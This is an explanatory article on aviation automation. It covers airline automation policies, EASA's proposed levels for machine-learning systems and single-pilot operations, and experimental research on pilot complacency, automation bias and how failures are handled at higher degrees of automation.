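Pilots can choose which automated systems to switch on, and airlines have written policies to guide that choice. *Automation Philosophy*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, reproduces one such policy without naming the airline. The policy required crews to be proficient at all levels and able "to move from one level of automation to another". They had to use whichever level best served safety, passenger comfort, public relations, schedule and economy. They also had to announce and acknowledge any change in the automation's status.

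In a simple version of such a policy, hand-flying is the lowest level. The next is the autopilot following headings and altitudes that the pilot dials in, and the highest is the autopilot following the route in the flight management system. Suppose a controller changes the landing runway a few minutes before the approach. If the crew stay at the highest level, one pilot has to enter the new approach in the computer and check it while the aircraft keeps descending. If they move down a level, they can dial in a new heading and rate of descent at once and reprogram the computer later. They can also disconnect the autopilot if flying by hand is quicker, then move back up when they have more time.

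The idea makes sense as a warning against typing when the aircraft needs steering, but it worked less well as the basis of a policy. In September 2013, a joint working group of two US aviation-safety bodies, PARC and CAST, submitted *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* to the FAA, with 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The group found that more airlines were documenting an automation policy, but that the policies needed to focus pilots' attention better on managing the flight path. According to ACT ARC, the group found that the policies of the time concentrated on the automated systems or on specified levels, when they should have presented automation as a tool for managing the flight path. The policies also varied widely.

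*Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a slide presentation, describes levels as useful for communicating about automation but hard to put into operation. Pilots use combinations of features, which are "not a simple linear hierarchy". The FAA's circular on flightpath management, *AC 120-123*, gives examples of combinations that pilots can use to practise manual flight. In one, the flight director and autothrottle are on and the autopilot is off, so the pilot only steers. In another, the flight director and autopilot are on and the autothrottle is off, so the pilot only controls the power.

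Neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle is clearly the higher level of automation, because each automates something the other doesn't, as with Fuel Forecast and Airport Finder. If an airline tells a pilot who has both on to move down a level, the pilot still has to decide which one to disconnect.

The PARC/CAST group's remedy, in Recommendation 9 of *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, was for airlines to have a clearly stated flight path management policy. The FAA issued its circular on flight path management on 21 November 2022 and lists it as active. *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*, a United States paper for ICAO's assembly, describes flight path management as assuring the intended guidance and control of an aircraft's trajectory and energy. It covers manual flying, managing automated systems, monitoring and energy management. In the Aviation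 Week article *New FAA Guidance Seeks To Unify Pilot Competencies*, Broderick noted that people had often treated several of these as independent skills.

Under a flight path policy, the crew with the late runway change would first agree on the path and speed they want, then choose systems that can achieve them. One pilot would keep watching the path while the other reprograms the computer. They may end up using the same systems as they would under the older policy based on levels. But the older policy only requires them to move down a level, even if the aircraft is still too high afterwards, while the newer one requires them to keep working until they have corrected the path.

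The working group based its finding on safety and operational data and on what airlines had learned from applying their policies. This evidence supports its account of the problems with older policies more strongly than its proposed remedy, because a review of older policies cannot show how crews perform under a new kind. Some official guidance still refers to levels. The *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State* (2023), from Thailand's regulator, CAAT, advises airlines to adopt the CAMI routine or a similar one, and has a chapter on choosing systems or "levels" of automation (the quotation marks are CAAT's).

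### European levels for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own scale for systems that contain machine learning, software that engineers train on data instead of programming rule by rule. A conventional autopilot therefore has no AI level, however much of the flight it handles. EASA defined the levels in a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It based them on the four-stage model and added a measure of the user's authority.

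| AI level | Function of the system | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: Human augmentation | Automation support to information acquisition or information analysis | Full |
| 1B: Human assistance | Automation support to decision-making | Full |
| 2A: Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action implementation | Full |
| 2B: Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Partial |
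| 3A: Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Not applicable |

EASA defines authority as the ability of either the user or the system to make decisions without the other's approval.

- **Directed** means that the user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
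- **Supervised** means that the user can still monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and actions with relative independence. The two maintain a shared situation awareness.
- **Safeguarded** means that the user oversees the operation and, upon an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it.
- **Non-supervised** means that no user is involved, so nobody can override the system.

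A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is at Level 1B. One that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot decides to is at Level 2A. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot in ordinary language and reallocates tasks between them during the flight. At Level 3A, an operator on the ground might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alert.

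Some of these levels cover a wide range of automation. EASA also gives Level 2A to a system that continues with an automatic landing at the decision height unless the pilot chooses to go around. This is about level 6 on the undersea scale, while configuring the aircraft on the pilot's decision is closer to level 1. EASA groups them together because the pilot can monitor and override both, but for a distracted pilot they differ as much as management by consent and management by exception. The boundary between Level 1 and Level 2A is also unclear. In EASA's overview, the user carries out all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows automatic action at that level too.

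An applicant classifies the whole AI-based system by the highest level it can reach, and assumes the higher level if in doubt. The classification doesn't change during a flight, even if the system is in a degraded mode. Ordinary levels of automation change whenever a pilot disconnects something, but EASA deliberately keeps its level fixed because it uses the level, along with the system's safety criticality, to determine which of its objectives the applicant must meet.

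EASA also limits what it will accept according to criticality. Its levels of development assurance for aircraft equipment start at A, the most demanding. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will initially exclude components that need assurance at level A or B. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. Applicants must describe how people will use the system in both normal and degraded conditions.

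The levels are not yet part of binding rules. EASA reported in its AI roadmap of May 2023 that it was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular project. On 10 November 2025, it responded to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act by publishing a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

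On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, for comment until 12 August. In the operations it considers, EASA (2026) expects the user to be either remotely present or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, describes one option for when the user is absent as "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces a watchful person.

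Both documents were still proposals in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described them to a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. The recent work it listed did not include the second rulemaking proposal. The conference paper also includes a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to a decision. It warns that users may trust a system too much or too little and that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough. Regulators should find out whether the role a design gives people is realistic when things go wrong.

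### Flying with one pilot at the controls

EASA's virtual co-pilot is an example for aircraft with a reduced crew, but manufacturers have proposed reducing crews with the automation airliners already have. They argued that this automation would allow one pilot to fly long parts of the cruise while the other sleeps, according to Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) in *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Its research project also considered single-pilot operations, in which an airliner would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

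EASA's test for eMCO was that the flight must be as safe as one with two pilots at the controls throughout. In June 2025, its researchers concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate this with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the lack of cross-checking among the risks the researchers could not adequately reduce. AFM's headline goes further than the study, which judged current cockpits and left open what future ones might allow.

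Losing the cross-check matters even if the equipment's reliability and level of automation stay the same. In the earlier example, if each pilot independently has a 90% chance of catching a failure, a crew of two will catch 99%. With one pilot, the share of failures that go unnoticed rises from 1% to 10%, and the expected harm from failures rises about tenfold. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because two pilots who look at the same displays can make the same mistake. The resting pilot could return to help, but might need time to wake up fully and understand the situation. Along with fatigue and boredom, the project studied this grogginess, known as sleep inertia, in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025).

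EASA paused its work towards new rules after the study. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, before EASA reconsiders, it wants cockpits to have autonomous safety backups and systems for managing workload, monitoring the pilot's health and detecting security threats. The international pilots' federation IFALPA, whose members' jobs are at stake, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks of eMCO to a tolerable level. EASA does not appear to have resumed the work, and it has not recommended letting airlines fly large airliners with one pilot at the controls.

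## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

In the speedbrake example, a modest drop in the share of failures pilots caught cancelled the benefit of automating. Psychologists began measuring the share of failures people catch in the early 1990s. They mostly tested volunteers who did several flight-like tasks at once on a desktop computer, though they later tested pilots and air traffic controllers too. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse". They divided its results into failures of monitoring, which researchers studied in the complacency experiments, and biased decisions, which they studied in the automation-bias experiments.

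### Constant and variable reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people each took part in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and manually managed the fuel in an aircraft's tanks. They also had to supervise an automatic system that monitored four gauges.

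*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of the same design with 24 people. In every ten-minute block, a gauge pointer moved away from its normal position 16 times. Usually the automation lit a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that, the pointer went back to normal by itself. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

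For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 faults in each block (87.5%) for half of them and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

In the 1993 results, participants caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. In the 1992 report, the two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later block. Both groups had detected faults well when they monitored the gauges without automation, so the people who later missed them knew what to look for. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, leaving every fault to the participants, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

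When monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The poor detection in the main experiment therefore depended on having other tasks to do. The instruction to concentrate on those tasks may have contributed, but the variable-reliability group received the same instruction and did much better.

A person's inattention can cancel out the whole advantage of better automation. If automation catches 14 of 16 faults and a person catches 33% of the rest, together they catch about 14.7. If the automation catches only 9 but the person catches 82% of the rest, the total is also about 14.7.

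The researchers had predicted the effect from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who meet a device several times in the same condition form a fixed idea of it and stop revising that idea. Automation whose performance keeps changing gives people less chance to form a fixed idea. The level of reliability seemed to make no difference, which surprised the researchers. People whose automation was 87.5% reliable did not differ significantly from people whose automation was 56.25% reliable. But with 24 participants in four subgroups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

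The gauges were at the edge of the screen, so participants might have had trouble seeing them while they worked the joystick. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this by moving the gauges to the centre. They used the same two reliability values with 12 non-pilots. Detection was again poor with constant reliability and better with variable reliability. The sample was small, but the result gives little support to the idea that a better position on the display would solve the problem.

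### Rare failures and experienced operators

Even the better automation in these experiments failed every five minutes on average, while a pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to this by letting the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Each participant had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one along with other tasks.

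More people caught the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both with the simple task and with the combination of tasks. People who had only the complex monitoring task did equally well in both periods. People can therefore monitor poorly even when they have no other work. Bainbridge had already pointed out, from earlier vigilance research, that a person's attention can lapse when watching a simple display on which almost nothing happens. The 1993 participants who only watched the gauges may have stayed alert because they had a failure to find at least every few minutes.

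Experiments have found complacency in experienced pilots, who know how serious a missed fault can be, as well as in volunteers with a few minutes' training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), covers several experiments on experienced operators. In one from 1998, pilots with about 440 hours of flight experience caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In another, from 2001, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when they used an engine-alerting system than when they did the task manually.

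In a 2005 experiment, experienced air traffic controllers worked in a realistic simulation in which pilots were responsible for keeping their own aircraft apart. An automated aid pointed out possible conflicts several minutes ahead. It missed one conflict near the end, and considerably fewer controllers detected that conflict than when they worked without the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both beginners and experts, and that simple practice does not remove it. They are referring to practice at the task, which is a separate remedy from practice at dealing with failures.

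Researchers still use the same kind of task battery, now in an open-source version called OpenMATB. In one recent experiment, 45 people worked for 30 minutes at five levels of automation, and the automation's reliability differed between groups. Participants spent only six minutes at each level, so this was not a direct repeat of the 1993 experiment, in which detection became substantially worse with constant reliability only after about 20 minutes. Other researchers have let an aid's reliability fall without warning and measured how far it must fall, in a given time, before people judge that it has failed. That is closer to the case of a sensor that slowly loses accuracy.

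### Looking without noticing

In the 2005 experiment, eye-tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. This supports the explanation that people save effort by checking less often.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the mode display, and often failed to notice when a mode changed automatically. Sometimes they looked at the mode label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

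Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people who supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants accepted it without checking all the relevant readings. Others opened the readings that contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway, either because they discounted what they saw or because they looked without taking it in.

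A pilot can appear to scan the instruments correctly and still miss a fault. A captain who sees a colleague look at the airspeed display every few seconds cannot tell whether the colleague would notice a wrong reading. Counts of how often people look at a display can therefore underestimate over-reliance on automation.

### Following a wrong instruction

Research on automation bias began with aids that tell people what is happening or what to do. In Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students did a tracking task while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could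 make mistakes, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Result, average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

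Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one followed none. The aid didn't improve students' performance on the tracking task, and they rated the work as equally difficult with or without it.

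The students still did better overall with the aid, giving about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. But that comparison treats all mistakes as equal. If a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a cockpit, the events that an alerting system misses could easily be that much more serious.

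Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with an automated cockpit. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that triggered no alert, such as a new altitude that didn't load correctly. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, even though the other engine indications contradicted the message. Yet the pilots had said that a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that reducing the engine to idle would be safer than shutting it down.

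About two-thirds of the pilots later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. An investigator who relied on the crew's account might therefore conclude that they had checked the message against other instruments. The false memories also suggest that pilots may believe they have cross-checked when they have not.

The fire result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. Ignoring a real fire could be disastrous, but an airliner can fly safely with one engine shut down, so a pilot with little time might reasonably act on a doubtful warning. The pilots' stated preference for idle power weakens this defence but doesn't rule it out. The unannounced failures are better evidence, because the pilots had nothing to gain by not checking.

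A second crew member helps less than one might expect. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) found that students in pairs were as likely as students working alone to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001) found that the errors also persisted in professional two-pilot crews, who had the same false memories of fire.

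The earlier calculation of how much a second pilot adds assumed that the two pilots check independently. Students working alone missed 41% of unannounced events, so pairs who checked independently would miss about 17%, but pairs did no better than individuals. When two people both wait for the same aid to alert them, the second adds little, and each may also leave some of the checking to the other.

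### Attention as the common cause

Researchers had treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap, because in both, people give too little attention to information that could show the automation is wrong.

In their model, three factors together determine how much attention a person gives to the underlying information, such as the gauges behind an alert. These are how readily the person relies on automation, the situation (especially how many other tasks compete for attention), and the properties of the automation, including its reliability and consistency.

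A lapse of attention has no visible effect if the automation works correctly, but leads to an omission or a commission error if it doesn't.

The model also includes feedback. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one becomes easier, which some psychologists call learned carelessness. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect. This would explain why the groups in the 1993 experiment diverged gradually, and why instructions alone do little. The experimenters gave participants an accurate warning, but participants had experiences that seemed to contradict it several times a minute.

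Some of Manzey's participants saw the contradictory readings but gave more weight to the aid, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. The model can account for these cases because it defines automation bias as partly a bias in judgement. But this also makes the model harder to test, since almost any error with an aid can count as a lapse in attention, a lapse in judgement or both.

### Trust and the first failure

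If complacency came from too much trust, people who trusted a system more should check it less, and some results support this. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They also tested whether participants detected a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants who trusted the system more tended to be worse at detecting failures.

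People can rely too much on an aid even when they underestimate its accuracy. Skitka's students estimated that their aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. One possible reason is that relying on an aid saves effort.

*Lessons Lost* (2021), a paper from MITRE, describes a study that used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency. Scores had a correlation of 0.60 with proneness to boredom and 0.71 with everyday lapses of attention and memory. The researchers concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent. But correlations this high also suggest that the questionnaire may partly measure general absent-mindedness, which has little to do with how people view automation.

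Researchers have also disagreed about the first-failure effect, a term with two meanings. It can mean that people handle the first failure of a previously perfect system worse than later ones because they don't expect it, or that trust drops after a first failure and then recovers slowly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of correct operation did, which fits both meanings. Other experiments have not consistently found that people handle the first failure worst.

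The 1993 experiment helps to explain the inconsistency. Participants whose automation had constant reliability faced at least two failures every ten minutes, and still missed most of them over several sessions. When they missed one, the pointer returned to normal without any message, so they had no reason to think that the automation had failed. A failure can reduce people's trust only if they find out about it. Experiments that tell participants about their misses should therefore produce a stronger first-failure effect than experiments that don't. Pilots are in the same position as the 1993 participants when a colleague or backup system corrects a fault without telling them.

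### When is checking less the right choice?

Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, describes complacency as a strategy and a natural result of automation that usually works as advertised. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because a person can look at only one thing at a time and will miss some faults even when dividing attention perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher must first work out how often the person should have checked, then show that the person checked less often. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people divide their attention among instruments, later proposed the terms "scepticism" for checking too much and "eutactic" for checking the right amount.

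A small model, invented here for illustration and not taken from Moray, shows how the right amount depends on the equipment. Suppose each check costs c, because it takes attention from other work. A fault occurs r times per hour on average, and an undetected fault does L of harm per hour. If a person checks n times per hour at regular intervals, a fault lasts on average half an interval, or 1/(2n) hours, before the next check finds it. The total cost per hour is then

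c × n + r × L / (2n)

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when

n = √(rL / 2c)

Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort, a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 hours, and an undetected fault does harm equal to 2,000,000 units per hour. The best rate is ten checks per hour, and a fault goes unnoticed for three minutes on average. If engineers make the equipment 100 times more reliable, the best rate falls to one check per hour, and a fault goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. The total of effort and expected harm falls from 20 units per hour to 2. The person checks at the best rate in both cases, but takes ten times as long to notice a fault in the more reliable equipment.

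The formula also implies that if an airspeed error does 100 times as much harm per hour on final approach as in the cruise, a pilot should check airspeed ten times as often on the approach. A pilot who kept to the cruise rate there would be complacent.

Some of the 1993 results fit this account. A person with no other tasks loses almost nothing by checking, so c is small and the best rate is high. This agrees with the finding that detection was nearly perfect when monitoring was the only task. The results for different levels of reliability fit less well. Participants had to catch seven faults per block with the less reliable constant automation and two with the more reliable version. The formula implies that people with the less reliable version should check almost twice as often, but their detection was not significantly different.

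Variable reliability is also a problem for the formula, at least in this simple form. Averaged over time, the variable automation was as reliable as the two constant versions taken together, yet people caught far more of its failures. On Moray's account, each check is worth more when reliability keeps changing, because the person learns from it how well the automation is currently working as well as whether a fault is present. Langer's explanation also predicts more checking, but an experimenter could distinguish the two by telling participants the exact reliability in advance. A rational checker would then have less to learn from extra checks, whereas someone with a fixed idea of the automation might still neglect to check it.

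The model also assumes that every check finds the fault, which the eye-tracking results contradict. If a person notices a fault only half the times they look at it, the fault lasts three times as long on average at the same rate of checking, and the best rate of checking rises by a factor of about 1.7. People who don't realize they can look at a fault without noticing it will check too little, even if they judge everything else correctly.

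Given Moray's objection, the complacency experiments still show clearly that people miss more failures under some conditions than others, but not how far people fall short of good monitoring, because the experimenters did not calculate what good monitoring would have been. The evidence of over-reliance is stronger where checking took little effort and the consequences of a miss were clear, as with the pilots who didn't confirm that a new altitude had loaded.

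### Is complacency a folk label?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the more basic objection that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that appears to explain an error but only gives it another broad name. Such labels don't break the error down into anything measurable. They are also hard to prove wrong, and people readily apply them to situations nobody has studied.

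Reports to NASA's incident database are coded using a definition of complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order. The person coding a report usually knows that the pilot missed something, but has no measure of the pilot's self-satisfaction. If the coder infers self-satisfaction from the miss and then gives it as the cause, the explanation is circular.

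Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied by defending the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure each separately from performance, and that a large body of experiments supports them. The complacency experiments support a similar defence. The 1992 team predicted that the two groups would start out equal and then diverge, and this prediction could have been wrong. Researchers can also use eye-tracking to measure how much people check, separately from whether they catch the fault.

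This reply works better for complacency as a description of behaviour than as a state of mind, because the experimental results can be explained without self-satisfaction, and measures of trust only sometimes predict monitoring. Competing tasks, steady reliability and a lack of feedback about missed failures account for most of what the experimenters observed. Designers or airlines can change each of these, whereas telling pilots to be less complacent gives them nothing specific to do.

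## Does a higher degree of automation make failures harder to handle?

In the complacency experiments, researchers varied how reliable the automation was but kept its share of the work fixed. Designers also have to choose how large that share should be. Many researchers expect that with more automation, people perform better and have less to do while it works, but cope worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a navigation system for surgeons. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but its failures should harm their performance more.

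Automation can fail by stopping, so that a person has to do the task by hand, or by continuing to run and giving wrong output. A faulty sensor often leaves a pilot with wrong output. But studies of the lumberjack effect usually measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task after the automation has stopped completely.

### Taking over from a navigation aid

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make decisions in a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, had a different role in each of five conditions.

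| Condition | What the expert system did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Gave no help |
| Decision support | Recommended a choice, which the person could ignore |
| Consensual | Carried out its choice if the person agreed |
| Monitored | Carried out its choice unless the person vetoed it |
| Full automation | Decided and acted without the person |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with automation took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. Both problems were worst after full automation and milder at the intermediate levels.

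Participants in the automated conditions understood less well what the facts of the situation meant for the decision. They still knew the basic facts, so poor monitoring doesn't explain the difference. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people understand a situation less well when they receive an answer than when they work one out.

The same could happen to a pilot in a managed descent. The pilot might read the altitude, speed and distance correctly without having worked out whether the aircraft can still lose enough height, because the flight management system does that calculation. If the system fails, the pilot has to do the calculation from scratch. Checking the instruments more often wouldn't prevent this delay. A few extra seconds are far more dangerous near the ground than in the cruise because the pilot has less time to respond.

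### Wrong advice about ice

Pilots can need to respond to ice in opposite ways depending on where it forms. If it makes the wing stall, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power. If it makes the tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and may need to retract the flaps. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a "smart icing system" that would help pilots by measuring in real time how ice was changing the aircraft's performance and control.

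Sarter, who worked on that project, and Schroeder tested two ways of presenting the system's output in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, which described the icing problem, another had a command display, which showed what to do about it, and the third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, and the aid was sometimes wrong. They also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

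Pilots with either display handled the ice better than those with no aid when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. The loss in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot with a wrong status display still has to choose an action, which gives them a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit the way the aircraft is flying. In unfamiliar conditions, pilots have less knowledge to check the display against.

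Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This is more cautious than a simple comparison of benefits and harms requires. In an invented example, a correct command is worth 1.2 units per approach and correct status information 1.0, while a wrong command does 10 units of harm and wrong status information 4. The command display is then better if the system is wrong on fewer than about 3% of approaches. But a designer who doesn't know the error rate in advance, or expects it to rise in unusual weather, has good reason to prefer the status display.

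The experiment had nine pilots in each group, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the differences are. It is still some of the most relevant evidence for aviation, because the participants were pilots, the aid kept running when it failed, and only one of the two displays left the choice of action to the pilot.

### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

Other experiments gave conflicting results. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. None compared a higher level at an early stage with a lower level at a later one, so Onnasch and colleagues didn't have to rank a pair like Fuel Forecast and Airport Finder.

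A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, but few of the original papers had reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used only the order of the results. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by each outcome, such as performance or workload. Conditions that did not differ significantly on an outcome shared a rank.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an experiment has three conditions, and people perform significantly better in the most automated one than in the other two, where performance doesn't differ.

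| Condition | Rank by degree of automation | Rank by performance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

A and B share the average of ranks 1 and 2. To calculate tau, take each pair of conditions in turn. A and C are in the same order in both rankings, and so are B and C. A and B are tied on performance, so they count neither way. All three pairs differ in degree of automation, but only two differ in performance. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the square root of the product of those two counts:

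tau = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.816

The same arithmetic shows how Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results of Endsley and Kiris's experiment, to which they gave a tau of −.837 for return-to-manual performance. Five conditions make ten pairs. This value is possible only if three conditions share a rank, which ties three pairs, and the other seven pairs all show worse performance with more automation: −7 / √(10 × 7) = −.837. The experiment therefore supports a general decline, but it did not find that performance got worse with every step up in automation.

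Onnasch and colleagues then averaged the taus for each outcome, giving every experiment equal weight.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | As predicted | No relation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

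The finding that more automation improves routine performance is well supported, but the evidence that it worsens performance after a failure is weaker. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. If more automation had no real effect on return-to-manual performance, a decline at least as large as the average they found would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A test for an effect in either direction gives about 6%, which misses the conventional 5% threshold. The result for situation awareness is almost exactly at the threshold even on the one-tailed test. For workload, the published test statistic corresponds to a probability of about .11, not the .056 printed beside it.

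Ranking also discards the size of differences. A tau of −1 can come from a very small difference if it is statistically significant, and a large difference counts as zero if the sample was too small to confirm it. Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment, described earlier, found that air traffic controllers performed worse when the aid missed a conflict, but the meta-analysis gives it a tau of zero for return-to-manual performance.

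Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis has no separate outcome category for wrong advice from automation. They treated errors such as following wrong advice as indirect signs of poor situation awareness, and kept return-to-manual performance for complete breakdowns. They included Sarter and Schroeder's experiment only under routine performance, where it has a tau of 1. The averages for failure and situation awareness therefore leave out how much worse the pilots did when the icing system was wrong. The meta-analysis is better evidence about an autopilot that disconnects than about one that keeps flying on a false airspeed.

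### A boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. They detected no effect from the number of tasks, the participants' experience or the way the automation displayed its workings, though with so few experiments they could easily have missed one. They found a stronger trade-off in six experiments in which the less automated system only gathered or analysed information and the more automated one also helped choose an action. In those six, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance.

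Researchers have proposed a critical boundary between the analysis and decision stages, beyond which failures become harder to handle. People remember material better if they produce it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. By the same reasoning, pilots who choose their own actions would understand the situation better and take over more easily. If a machine made the choice, they would lose that advantage even if they could see the same information.

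The figure of −.90 is based on very little data, because the published results list return-to-manual performance for only two of the six experiments. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) has a tau of −1 and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) has −.816, which average −.908. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The figure for routine performance is harder to reproduce, because the six published values average .74 rather than .68.

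These two experiments also account for much of the overall decline in performance after failure at higher degrees of automation. The other seven taus for return-to-manual performance are −.837, −.408, −.333, 0, 0, .025 and .333. Their average, −.17, is not significantly different from zero on the same one-tailed test. The evidence for a general decline therefore depends heavily on one research team's results, although those results may be right and there may still be an effect in the other seven.

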